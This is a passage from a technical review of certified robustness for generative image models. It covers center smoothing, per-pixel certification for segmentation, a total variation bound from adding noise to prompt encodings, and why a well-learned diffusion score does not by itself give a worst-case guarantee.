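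- A distribution guarantee limits the distance between $P_e$ and $P_{e+\delta}$. That distance could be the Wasserstein distance or the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event.
- An event guarantee limits the change in the probability of one chosen event, such as "a safety filter accepts the picture".

An image guarantee for every seed implies a Wasserstein guarantee. If we pair the pictures that share a seed, no pair is more than $\eta$ apart, so the average distance is at most $\eta$. The image guarantee doesn't imply an event guarantee, because a tiny change may be enough to make the safety filter reject a picture it would otherwise just barely accept.

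A total variation guarantee limits how much the probability of any event can change, but it doesn't limit how much the picture from an individual seed can change. Suppose a change in the prompt swaps pictures among the seeds, so that each seed produces a different picture than before. The distribution of pictures is the same, so the total variation distance is zero, but a user who reruns a favourite seed gets a different picture.

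Total variation can also be far too strict. If a changed prompt makes every picture slightly brighter, the old and new distributions may have no exact picture in common. Their total variation distance is then 1, the maximum, although nobody could see the difference. So an ordinary generator will often fail a total variation guarantee at any radius. Adding noise to its input changes this, as derived below.

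### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) uses randomized smoothing to build a guarantee that covers image outputs. The method works for any function $f$ whose outputs can be compared using a distance $d$. It adds Gaussian noise to the input $x$ many times, computes the output each time and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The smoothed output $\bar f(x)$ is the centre of that ball.

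To move the centre far, an attacker has to move about half of the outputs. A few outliers outside the ball have no effect on the centre, though they would shift an average. Averaging many different pictures also produces a blur.

The proof is short. Let $R$ be a radius such that, for every input $x'$ within the attacker's limit, the ball of radius $R$ around $\bar f(x)$ contains more than half of the noisy outputs for $x'$. Now pick one such $x'$. Its own smallest ball, with centre $\bar f(x')$ and radius $r'$, contains at least half of the same outputs. The two shares add up to more than one, so the balls must have some output $y$ in common, and the triangle inequality gives

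$$d\big(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\big)\;\le\; d\big(\bar f(x),y\big)+d\big(y,\bar f(x')\big)\;\le\; R+r'.$$

The ball of radius $R$ around $\bar f(x)$ also contains half of the outputs for $x'$, and $r'$ is the smallest radius of any ball that does. So $r'\le R$, and the smoothed output moves by at most $2R$.

Finding $R$ requires information about outputs at inputs that nobody has sampled. The smoothing formula for classifiers provides it, because whether the output lands in a given ball is a yes-or-no question. If the output lands in the ball with probability $p$ at $x$, it does so with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma)$ at $x'$. This bound is above one half when $p$ is greater than $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$, which is 0.84 for $\epsilon=\sigma$.

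The certifier measures how far the noisy outputs for $x$ lie from the centre. Apart from small allowances for sampling error, $R$ is the 84th percentile of these distances. If $R$ is 0.1, changing $x$ by a length of up to $\sigma$ can move the smoothed output by at most 0.2. For $\epsilon=2\sigma$ the certifier needs the 98th percentile, so the outputs farthest from the centre begin to determine the bound.

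In practice the bound is $3R$ rather than $2R$. Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for general distances, so Kumar and Goldstein instead center the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two outputs in a ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart, so a ball of radius $2r$ around any one of them contains all the rest. The approximate ball then has at most twice the smallest possible radius, which makes the bound $R+2R=3R$.

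For pictures the factor rises to 10. Kumar and Goldstein measure the distance between pictures with LPIPS, which runs both through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their internal features. Squared differences can violate the triangle inequality. For example, the points 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 1 between neighbours but 4 from end to end. They do satisfy a weaker inequality, in which the direct distance is at most twice the sum of the other two. Under it, the approximate ball can be four times as large as the best one, and the step that joins the two balls gains a factor of 2, so the bound is $2(R+4R)=10R$.

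Kumar and Goldstein tested this on BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 latent variables into an ImageNet-style picture of 128 by 128 pixels in a single pass. The attacker changes the latent variables, whose role is roughly that of the starting noise in a diffusion model. Kumar and Goldstein certified fifty randomly chosen inputs against changes of length 0.01 to 0.05, using noise with a standard deviation equal to the attacker's limit or two thirds of it. Certifying one input took about three minutes on one graphics card and, based on the settings they report, required generating roughly 14,000 pictures.

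The smoothed pictures looked much like the originals, and the measured distance between them stayed low. The certified bound grew faster with the input radius than in the other experiments, which Kumar and Goldstein put down to the factor of 10. The input radii are also small. A list of 128 standard Gaussian numbers, the usual input for such a generator, has a typical length of about 11, so a change of 0.05 is less than half a per cent of it. (The paper also gives 0.8 for a safety margin that its own definition limits to one half, which is probably a misprint.)

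*FouRA* (2024), a paper on adapting text-to-image models, gives reference pictures for LPIPS, and a group of near-identical ones scores about 0.35. For center smoothing's bound of $10R$ to guarantee that distance, $R$ must be no more than 0.035, so most of the noisy outputs have to lie within 0.035 of the centre. The comparison is rough because LPIPS values vary with the picture size and the set-up.

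The method does better where outputs are simpler. Kumar and Goldstein also certified a face detector, which draws a box around each face. When the attacker's limit was twice the noise level, the certificate guaranteed that the box for an attacked picture would overlap the box for the clean one by at least 80 per cent. The factor was only 3, and a face detector has one right answer to return to under noise, whereas a generator may have many.

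### Fresh noise makes the ball grow

In the BigGAN test, the latent variables fully determine the picture. But a text-to-image system normally draws new starting noise for each picture, even for the same prompt. If that noise is part of $f$, the outputs in center smoothing include the whole range of pictures the prompt can produce, and the smallest ball has to contain half of them.

Suppose fewer than a quarter of the pairs of pictures for one prompt are within some distance $D$ of each other. A ball that contains half the pictures contains both members of a random pair at least a quarter of the time, and two pictures in a ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart. So $2r$ and the certified bound $2R$ must both be greater than $D$. The certificate therefore does not rule out an attack that changes the picture by more than $D$, and many pairs of ordinary pictures for that prompt are already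 more than $D$ apart. With LPIPS and the factor of 10, the same argument gives a bound of at least $2.5D$.

$D$ is unlikely to be small for Stable Diffusion. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that the seed alone strongly influences the style and layout of a picture. Developers also want this variety. *Spectral Amplitude Purification in Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) generates four pictures for each of 128 prompts and averages the LPIPS distance over all six pairs. It treats a higher average as better, while center smoothing needs nearly the same quantity to be low.

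Fixing the seed removes the conflict. With a deterministic sampler, $f$ then returns one picture for each prompt encoding, and the ball only has to contain the changes caused by noise in the encoding. But the certificate covers only one prompt with one seed, so each new seed needs a new certificate. An image guarantee is therefore better suited to a tool that makes reproducible edits to a given picture than to one meant to generate varied new images.

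### Certifying two million pixels

Perhaps the certifier could handle each pixel separately instead of comparing whole pictures. Researchers have done this for segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of a photograph a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". The output is as large as a picture, but each label comes from a short list.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies segmentations of street scenes with 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or 2,097,152 labels per picture. Treating the whole segmentation as one class fails because changing a single pixel's label produces a different class. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also works poorly, because one unstable pixel lowers the radius reported for the whole picture.

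Testing each pixel separately also weakens the overall guarantee. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the only general limit on the chance of at least one error is the sum of these risks over all pixels. For roughly two million pixels, that sum is about 2,097, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit guarantees nothing. To keep the overall risk at 0.1 per cent, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, allows each pixel a risk of about $5\times10^{-10}$.

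Fischer and colleagues certify a pixel only if its most common label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$ under noise, and abstain on other pixels. If the true probability were $\tau$ or lower, $n$ noisy copies would all agree on that label with probability at most $\tau^n$. For $\tau=0.75$, a single pixel needs 25 copies in full agreement to bring the risk of a wrong certificate down to 0.1 per cent. Keeping the same total risk across two million pixels takes 75 copies per pixel, because the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels.

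Pixels where the copies disagree need more copies, and a higher threshold increases the number needed for every pixel. At $\tau=0.95$, a pixel needs 419 copies even if they all agree. In one test with 300 copies, Fischer and colleagues saw accuracy fall gently up to $\tau=0.92$ and then collapse, because 300 copies were too few to prove anything about any pixel. They mostly use Holm's correction, which tests the clearest pixels first and relaxes the requirement a little after each success.

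With noise of 0.25 and $\tau=0.75$, every certified pixel keeps its label under any change of Euclidean length up to 0.17. At full resolution, the method labelled 88 per cent of pixels correctly with a certificate and abstained on 11 per cent. An ordinary network without a certificate labelled 97 per cent correctly. The certified method took 93 seconds per picture, compared with half a second for the ordinary network.

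Abstentions rise quickly with the radius. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) first cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model, which helps at high noise. At a radius of 0.67, its best system still abstains on 53 per cent of the pixels in street scenes and 62 per cent in a more varied collection. Small objects are affected most. For chest X-rays at the same radius, *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified overlap score of 0.90 out of 1 for the lungs but only 0.28 for the collarbones.

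Segmentation is good evidence that a certificate can cope with a high-dimensional output. The number of outputs is manageable there because each pixel has one stable label to vote for. A generated pixel has a brightness, which rarely repeats exactly, so the certifier could track its median instead. By the same formula, when $\epsilon=\sigma$ an attack can't push that median outside the range between the brightness's original 16th and 84th percentiles. But if the seed decides whether a dog stands on the left or the right, that range runs from the brightness of the dog to the brightness of the grass.

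### A bound that ignores the size of the picture

Votes, balls and medians all combine many noisy outputs into one stable output. A generator doesn't need that step, because it is meant to return a random picture. The guarantee in randomized smoothing comes from the noise, and the majority vote is only one way to use it, although Qi and colleagues describe the method as adding noise and then taking a majority vote.

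The smoothed generator encodes the prompt as $e$, adds Gaussian noise $\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ to the encoding once, runs the original generator on $e+\xi$ with a fresh seed, and returns the picture. Producing a picture takes no more computation than before. How much can an attacker change the distribution of these pictures by shifting the encoding by $\delta$?

The first step compares only the noisy encodings. They follow two Gaussians of equal width, one centred on $e$ and the other on $e+\delta$. The event that separates them best is "the encoding lies on the $e$ side of the plane halfway between the centres". That plane is at a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert/2$ from each centre, so the event has probability $\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert/2\sigma)$ under the first Gaussian and $1-\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert/2\sigma)$ under the second. The difference is the total variation distance:

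$$\mathrm{TV}\;=\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

*The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives a more general form of this formula, for any two Gaussians with the same covariance.

The second step carries the bound over to the pictures. Devroye and colleagues point out that applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the total variation distance between them. The reason is that one can draw the two noisy encodings as a pair in such a way that they differ with a probability of exactly TV. Whenever they are equal, running the generator on both with the same seed gives the same picture. So the pictures differ with a probability of at most TV, and no event can change in probability by more than that. For every change of length up to $\epsilon$,

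$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\text{pictures from } e,\ \text{pictures from } e+\delta\big)\;\le\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The bound is 0.20 at $\epsilon=\sigma/2$ and 0.38 at $\epsilon=\sigma$. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the network, the sampler or the number of steps, so it holds for any generator. Computing it requires no sampling, so it is exact rather than true with 99 per cent confidence.

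For a single event, such as a picture passing some test, the classifier formula gives a tighter limit. The formula applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes for text models, and the chance that a picture passes is such a function of the encoding. If the smoothed generator's picture passes with probability $p$ before the attack, it passes with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma)$ afterward.

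| Attacker's limit $\epsilon$ | Largest change in any event's probability | An event at 0.99 stays above | An event at 0.01 stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma/2$ | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An event of probability 0.99 still has probability at least 0.91 after an attack of length $\epsilon=\sigma$, whereas the general bound would guarantee only 0.61. The full drop of 0.38 allowed by that bound is possible only near the middle of the range, where an event's probability can fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Rare failures can still become many times more common. An attack of length $\sigma$ could raise the share of unacceptable pictures from one in a hundred to nine in a hundred.

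An event guarantee needs an estimate of $p$, which the owner can get by generating pictures. If 688 smoothed pictures in a row pass the test, the owner can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.99.

This is a strong counterexample to the broad reading of the claim in Qi and colleagues. The output of Stable Diffusion is a high-dimensional continuous distribution, and a method built for classifiers bounds how much that distribution can change. The only adaptation is to leave out the vote. Dimension does affect the conversion of this bound into distances between pictures. Kumar and Goldstein compare their method with an older bound on the average output. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the older bound equals the total variation bound multiplied by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values. At $\epsilon=2\sigma$ it is 19 for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 38 for CIFAR-10.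 For Stable Diffusion it would be about 605.

Seferis and colleagues have applied an event guarantee to a different kind of generator, LLaVA 1.6, which reads images and text. They add noise to the image that accompanies a harmful request, have the model answer many times, and use a second language model to judge each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the smoothing formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can reverse the majority. The average radius was similar to that of image classifiers, but for one of the four requests they plot, the model mostly gave harmful answers, so nothing could be certified.

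The certificate depends on the judge's accuracy. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius stays valid if the judge errs less than half of the time, but their proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose half of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses four in five of those but never mislabels a harmless one. It is wrong about only 40 per cent of the answers, but it labels 90 per cent of them harmless. A detector of unsafe pictures could easily have a similar imbalance, so anyone who certifies an event should measure both kinds of error.

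### Image quality and large prompt changes

The total variation bound does not indicate image quality, because it holds even when there is so much noise that every prompt produces the same mixture of pictures.

The same formula limits how much noise can be added to a useful generator. Suppose the prompt "a cat" should give a cat at least 99 per cent of the time, and "a dog" should give one at most 1 per cent of the time. The noise limits how fast that probability can change between the prompts, so their encodings have to be at least $4.65\sigma$ apart. This means $\sigma$ can be at most about a fifth of the distance between the closest prompts that ought to give different pictures. At that level, an attacker would have to move the encoding of "a cat" half of the way to "a dog" before cats could stop being the majority of the pictures, which is about the strongest guarantee one could reasonably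 want. But this is the most favourable case, and a real generator may lose quality at much lower noise.

The experiments on noisy prompt encodings cover only low noise levels. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the text encodings in Stable Diffusion, to stop the model from reproducing its training pictures. The noise had minimal effect on quality, as measured by FID and CLIP score, but it also did little to reduce copying. In the setting with the most copying, the similarity to training pictures fell only from 0.663 to 0.639, whereas replacing or adding random words lowered it to 0.555. Noise this weak seems to leave the pictures much as they were, but it also gives a small certified radius, because the radius is proportional to the noise level $\sigma$.

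*FPAN* (2025), which has the same aim, adds strong noise to the encodings of individual words. Image quality was poor when all the most informative words received noise, because this disrupted the prompt's meaning. FID improved steadily as the share of noisy words fell to about a fifth. Neither paper computes a certified radius, so neither shows whether any noise level gives both good images and a useful radius.

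It is also unclear how real attacks on prompts translate into $\epsilon$. Attackers change letters and words, and the text encoder determines how far the encoding moves. The prompt encoding in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 59,136 values, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each has a typical length of about $243\sigma$, but the guarantee is only meaningful for shifts of up to two or three $\sigma$. If a changed word moves the encoding further than that, the bound approaches 1 and the guarantee becomes almost meaningless.

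A 50-letter prompt has 1,250 variants with one letter replaced, so the owner could encode them all and measure the largest shift in the text encoder's output. Replacing five letters, as in the attack on Stable Diffusion that *Responsible Diffusion* describes, allows about 20 trillion variants. Covering those would require a proven limit on how far the encoder's output can shift, which is hard to obtain because text encoders use attention.

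Another option is to add noise to the words, for example by replacing some at random, and to certify against a certain number of changed words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this for a safety filter that reads text and images together. Random replacement throughout the text can change its meaning, and it caused most of the filter's loss of accuracy. For its certificates against added text, the paper therefore lets the attacker append words only at the end and adds noise only to those words, which leaves the original request intact. A user who asks an image generator for a picture of a cat would also want the word "cat" left intact.

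## Does a well-learned score give a worst-case guarantee?

The total variation bound for noisy prompt encodings holds for any generator, even an untrained one. A diffusion model learns the score of noised pictures, and several theorems describe what follows when it has learned that score well. If those theorems held against attackers, a model could have a certificate without adding noise to its prompts.

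Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved one of the best known. It concerns the average squared error of a score network $s_\theta$ at noise level $t$:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}\left[\lVert s_\theta(x,t)-\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

Suppose that, at every noise level, this error is at most about $\gamma^2$ and the true score has Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose also that the data have a finite variance and a finite Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) from a Gaussian. Then the distribution of generated pictures is within about $\gamma$ of the real one in total variation, after a number of steps that grows like $L^2d/\gamma^2$ for pictures with $d$ values.

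The theorem assumes a small average error because that is what training achieves. Some earlier theorems required a small error at every point, but Chen and colleagues explain that the learned score can't be expected to be accurate where the true density is very low, because the training set has few or no samples there.

### What an average leaves open

A certificate needs a bound at every point an attacker can reach, but mean squared error is an average. It can be 0.01 even when the error has length 100 on a set of noised pictures with probability one in a million, since $100^2\times10^{-6}=0.01$.

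Some good estimators are wrong by design where the density is low. The estimator in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) returns a score of zero wherever its estimate of the density falls below a threshold. The true score there is usually far from zero. A standard Gaussian's score, for example, has size 5 at five standard deviations from the centre. The estimator's average error still shrinks at the best possible rate, because so few noised pictures fall in those regions.

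Rare failures might seem harmless if an attacker had to travel far to find one, but in high dimensions they are close to almost everything. Take a deterministic sampler whose output is within 0.01 of the real distribution in total variation. That guarantee allows one starting noise in a hundred to produce static. By a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the bad starting noises have probability $p$, then the starting noises within distance $r$ of a bad one have probability at least

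$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r\right).$$

With $p=0.01$ and $r=4.65$ this is 0.99. So for 99 per cent of starting noises, a change of length 4.65 or less reaches a bad one, whatever shape the bad set has. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 values and a typical length of 128, so the change is under 4 per cent. If only one starting noise in a million is bad, a change of length 7.1 is enough for the same 99 per cent.

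This attacker needs to see the starting noise before changing it. An attacker who must choose the change in advance can do much less. The smoothing formula applies again, and a fixed shift of length 1 can raise the share of bad pictures from 1 per cent to at most 9 per cent. The average guarantee therefore has some value when the attacker can't see the noise, but very little otherwise.

A bad score estimate needn't look irregular, either. In *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an older sampler that follows the score of the data at a single noise level for a long time, adding fresh noise as it goes. Their data form a Gaussian centred $7\sqrt d$ from the origin. Their score estimate is exact more than $5\sqrt d$ from the origin, where nearly all the data lie. Within $4\sqrt d$ it points back to the origin instead, and between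 those distances it changes smoothly.

The average error of this estimate, measured on the data, shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, and the estimate's Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with $d$. But a sampler that starts near the origin stays there for an exponentially long time. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and the data centred at a distance of 42.4, the measured score error was zero to every printed digit. The KL divergence between the data and the samples was about 22,800, compared with 6.2 for a sampler using the true score.

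Diffusion models avoid this failure because their theorems require a small average error at every noise level, and because the sampler starts from pure noise, which is similar to the noisiest training pictures. At each later level, the sampler's pictures stay similar to the noised pictures used in training. An attacker who chooses the starting noise or supplies a picture for editing can make them differ. Cao and colleagues describe their own construction as adversarial and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces a similar score.

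But a classifier's training loss is also an average over pictures, so a low loss doesn't guarantee anything about the worst picture within a given radius. The certificate comes from a separate calculation on the trained network, which has to be stable but doesn't have to be accurate. A score network would also need a separate calculation, however well it had learned the score, and errors in the score wouldn't rule out a certificate.

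### How score errors reach the pictures

Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues work out how errors in the score turn into errors in the generated distribution. Their main tool, the Wasserstein uncertainty propagation theorem, compares two samplers. Each starts from its own distribution and follows its own field of arrows for a time $T$, and both add the same amount of fresh noise along the way.

The theorem has three assumptions. The first field has a finite Lipschitz constant $L_1$. The squared difference between the two fields, averaged over the places that the second sampler visits and added up over the run, is at most $\gamma^2$. And the pictures lie in a box of size $R$ whose opposite faces join up, so that a path leaving on one side comes back on the other. (The box keeps the mathematics simple, and the paper expects similar results for ordinary space.) Then, with $W_1$ for the Wasserstein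 distance,

$$W_1(\text{end}_1,\text{end}_2)\;\le\;C\,R^{3/2}\left(1+\sqrt{L_1}\right)\big(W_1(\text{start}_1,\text{start}_2)+\gamma\big).$$

A companion bound applies to total variation distance if the average gap between the fields is small at every moment, not only over the whole run.

The proof starts from the fact that two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance if every function with slope at most 1 has nearly the same average under both. Let $\psi$ be such a function of the final picture, and let $\varphi(x,t)$ be the average value of $\psi$ at the end of the run if the first sampler is at $x$ at time $t$. The gap between the two samplers' averages of $\psi$ is then the gap between their averages of $\varphi$ at the start, plus the slope of $\varphi$ times the difference between the fields, added up over the run.

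The guarantee therefore depends on how steep $\varphi$ can become. The textbook bound on its slope grows exponentially with the running time. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues avoid this by using the fresh noise, which blurs $\varphi$ at every moment and keeps its slope within a factor of about $\sqrt{L_1}$. Their result applies only to the stochastic sampler, because the deterministic one adds no fresh noise.

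For a diffusion model trained on $N$ pictures from a distribution $\pi$, the theorem leads to

$$W_1(\pi,\text{output})\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{t_0}+R^{3/2}\left(1+\sqrt{L_\theta}\right)\left(R\,e^{-\omega T/R^2}\,W_1(\pi,u)+\sqrt{e}+\sqrt{K\,W_1(\pi^N,\pi)}\right).$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and $L_\theta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score network. The other terms each have their own source:

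- $\sqrt{t_0}$ comes from early stopping. Samplers usually stop at a small positive noise time $t_0$, so the pictures keep a trace of noise.
- The exponential term comes from the starting distribution $u$. The sampler starts from pure noise, while real pictures noised for a time $T$ still hold a faint trace of the originals. It shrinks quickly as $T$ grows, at a rate set by a constant $\omega$.
- $\sqrt e$ is the average score error left after training, measured on noised copies of the training pictures. A network that is too small to fit the score has a large $e$.
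- The last term comes from the training set $\pi^N$, which stands in for the whole distribution. The factor $K=1+|\log\delta|/\sqrt{t_0}+T\lVert s_\theta\rVert_{C^2}^2$ comes from converting the training loss into an error against the true score. It grows with the size of the network's output and its first and second derivatives. It also grows as $\delta$, a lower limit on the density of the slightly noised data, approaches zero.

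Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues also note that the bound leaves out the discretisation error from replacing a continuous equation with a finite number of steps.

All of these errors arise without an attacker. The bound also doesn't give a number for an actual model, because the paper doesn't compute the hidden constant, which depends on the dimension, and $L_\theta$ is hard to bound tightly for any deep network, especially one with attention.

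The training-set term may be very large. Without further assumptions on the data, $W_1(\pi^N,\pi)$ shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 images, $d = 3{,}072$, so halving this distance would require multiplying the size of the training set by $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits.

Still, the propagation theorem also applies when the two fields differ for reasons other than estimation error. Suppose the second field is the same network with a changed prompt. Both samplers start from the same noise, so the starting distance is zero. If someone could prove that the network's output changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of change in the prompt encoding, then $\gamma$ would be at most $L_e\sqrt T$ times the length of the change. The theorem would then give a Wasserstein guarantee against every prompt change up to a given length in the encoding. The argument lacks proven values for $C$, $L_1$ and $L_e$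 that are small enough to be useful, and a treatment of the discretisation error.

A guarantee is harder to give when the copy's weights have changed. The theorem uses the Lipschitz constant of one network and an average over pictures from the other. The owner therefore needs one of these quantities from the thief's copy either way, unless the owner can bound the change in the field at every point.

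Early stopping creates another difficulty. Reducing $t_0$ removes the first error term, but the network then has to fit the score at lower noise, where the score is rougher and has a larger Lipschitz constant. The bound is infinite at $t_0=0$.

### How steep can the true score be?

A data set with only two values shows where the roughness comes from. Suppose that each "picture" is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. (DDPM also shrinks the picture slightly, which barely matters here.)

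Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models*, use a general formula for the best guess at the clean picture. It is a weighted average of the training pictures, and each weight reflects how likely that picture was to produce the noisy one. For the two-point data this average is

$$m(x)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

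and the score is the step from the noisy value to the best guess, divided by $\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)=\frac{m(x)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Since $\tanh$ has slope 1 at zero, the slope of the score at $x=0$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma=0.1$ the slope of the score is $10{,}000-100=9{,}900$. Moving $x$ from $-0.02$ to $0.02$ changes the best guess from $-0.96$ to $0.96$. A network that predicts the noise outputs $-\sigma$ times the score, so its slope has size 990 at the same point. Both slopes grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

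| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope of the true score at 0 | Chance that a noised value lands within 0.1 of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 2 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 1 in $10^{19}$ |
| 0.01 | about 100 million | less than 1 in $10^{1700}$ |

So no finite Lipschitz constant for the true score holds at every noise level, and the assumption in Chen and colleagues' theorem fails for such data. Chen and colleagues handle this case with a separate result for a sampler that stops early, and they measure its error in Wasserstein distance.

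But the true score is steepest where noised training data almost never fall. At $\sigma=0.1$, a training run would need about $10^{19}$ noised values to expect one near zero, so a network that fails to copy the steep part has hardly any more loss. Suppose the network replaces $\tanh$ with the straight line $2x$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and estimates $-1$ below that range and $+1$ above it. The steepest slope of its score falls from 9,900 to 100, while the mean squared error of its estimate rises by less than $3\times10^{-7}$, because only noise beyond five standard deviations reaches the altered stretch.

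The training loss would be just as insensitive to wild swings in the network between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A certificate would depend on the trained network's Lipschitz constant, which neither the true score nor a low loss determines.

The score can only be so smooth, because a sampler has to separate the starting noises that end at $+1$ from those that end at $-1$. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz score only at positive noise levels. Under that assumption, it proves a lower bound on the density that the model gives to points near the data but not on them, so a model with a smooth score will generate some implausible pictures.

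More training pictures create more steep places. Zhang and colleagues show that in the limit of no noise, the best guess is the training picture nearest to the noisy one. They regard the singularity in this limit as inherent in diffusion models, and argue that samplers needn't avoid it, since the last DDPM step outputs the best guess directly. A rule that picks the nearest training picture is a classifier with one label per picture, and its output jumps at the boundaries halfway between them. A perfectly learned score therefore has decision boundaries too, although Qi and colleagues contrast the score estimates of diffusion models with the decision boundaries of classifiers. A perfectly learned score would also make the model reproduce its training set, so a useful network has to be smoother than the ideal one.

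### An infinite slope in time

A diffusion model's network takes both the noisy picture and the time step as inputs. In *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023) found an infinite Lipschitz constant with respect to the time step.

Let $a_t$ be the weight of the image in the noised copy at time $t$, and $\nu_t=\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$ the weight of the noise. An ideal noise-predicting network outputs $\epsilon(x,t)=-\nu_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$. Its rate of change in time is

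$$\frac{\partial\epsilon}{\partial t}=-\frac{d\nu_t}{dt}\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)-\nu_t\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla_x\log p_t(x),\qquad \frac{d\nu_t}{dt}=-\frac{a_t}{\nu_t}\,\frac{da_t}{dt}.$$

As $t$ approaches zero, $\nu_t$ does too, so $d\nu_t/dt$ grows without limit unless $da_t/dt$ is zero at $t=0$. By the theorem, if $da_t/dt$ and the score are both nonzero at $t=0$, then either the network's time derivative or the second term on the right is unbounded. Yang and colleagues assume that the noised distribution changes smoothly, which suggests that the time derivative is the unbounded one. They check that three common noise schedules (linear, quadratic and cosine) satisfy the condition on $a_t$.

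This blow-up can occur without the one in the two-point example. If the data follow a standard Gaussian, the score is $-x$ at every noise level and the ideal output is $\nu_t x$. The output's slope in $x$ is $\nu_t$, which never exceeds 1, but its slope in time is infinite at $t = 0$ for any nonzero $x$, because $\nu_t$ grows like $\sqrt t$ near zero.

The sampler sets the time step, so an attacker who alters a picture, a prompt or the starting noise doesn't control it. The infinite slope in time therefore doesn't prevent a certificate against those changes. It does affect how accurately a sampler with finitely many steps can follow the continuous equation. It can also disturb training, because a network that has to change very fast near $t=0$ may fit other times less well.

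Yang and colleagues remove most of the steepness by dividing the 100 time steps nearest to the clean picture, out of 1,000, into five blocks of 20. They give the network the same time value throughout each block, so its output has zero slope in time there. They prove that the resulting error in the ideal prediction vanishes as the blocks shrink, but the proof requires the score at each point to stay bounded near zero noise. The two-point example doesn't meet this condition, because the score at $x=0.5$ is about $0.5/\sigma^2$.

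Sharing time steps improved image quality on FFHQ, a collection of photographs of faces. The FID of a network with 131 million parameters fell from 9.50 to 6.62, measured on 10,000 generated images. In a separate comparison on 50,000 images, an ordinary DDPM with 692 million parameters scored 6.88. With shared time steps, a network of that size scored 4.22, and the 131-million-parameter network scored 5.21, better than the larger ordinary DDPM. With a fast sampler that runs the network only 50 times per picture, sharing time steps lowered the FID from 24.48 to 13.52.

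So added smoothness can improve quality, at least where the steepness served little purpose, but the amount matters. Quality worsened gradually as Yang and colleagues extended the sharing to more time steps, and it was also worse with only two blocks. Penalising steepness in time during training helped much less, giving an FID of 9.18 compared with 9.50 for the untreated network. They did not test the method on large text-to-image models.

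They also measured stability to changes in the picture by adding small random noise to the network's input at step 100 and recording how far its prediction of the clean picture moved. At a noise scale of 0.2, the ordinary model's prediction moved 42 per cent further than that of the model with shared steps. This suggests that smoothing the network over time also made it somewhat less sensitive to changes in the picture. But a test with random changes is far weaker evidence than one with worst-case changes, as the tests of SleeperMark showed.

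### When the whole distribution shifts

A worst case does appear in the score theory of Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*. They suppose that a model learns from pictures with distribution $p_0$ and then meets pictures with a different distribution $q_0$. The new distribution can be anything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the old one, measured by $W_2$, a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the root-mean-square distance moved. Write $E_t(\hat s,q_0)$ for the average squared error of a score estimate $\hat s$ at noise level $t$, when the noised pictures and the true score both come from $q_0$. (The average also runs over possible training sets.) Their risk is the largest value that the mean of this error over noise levels can take under any allowed shift:

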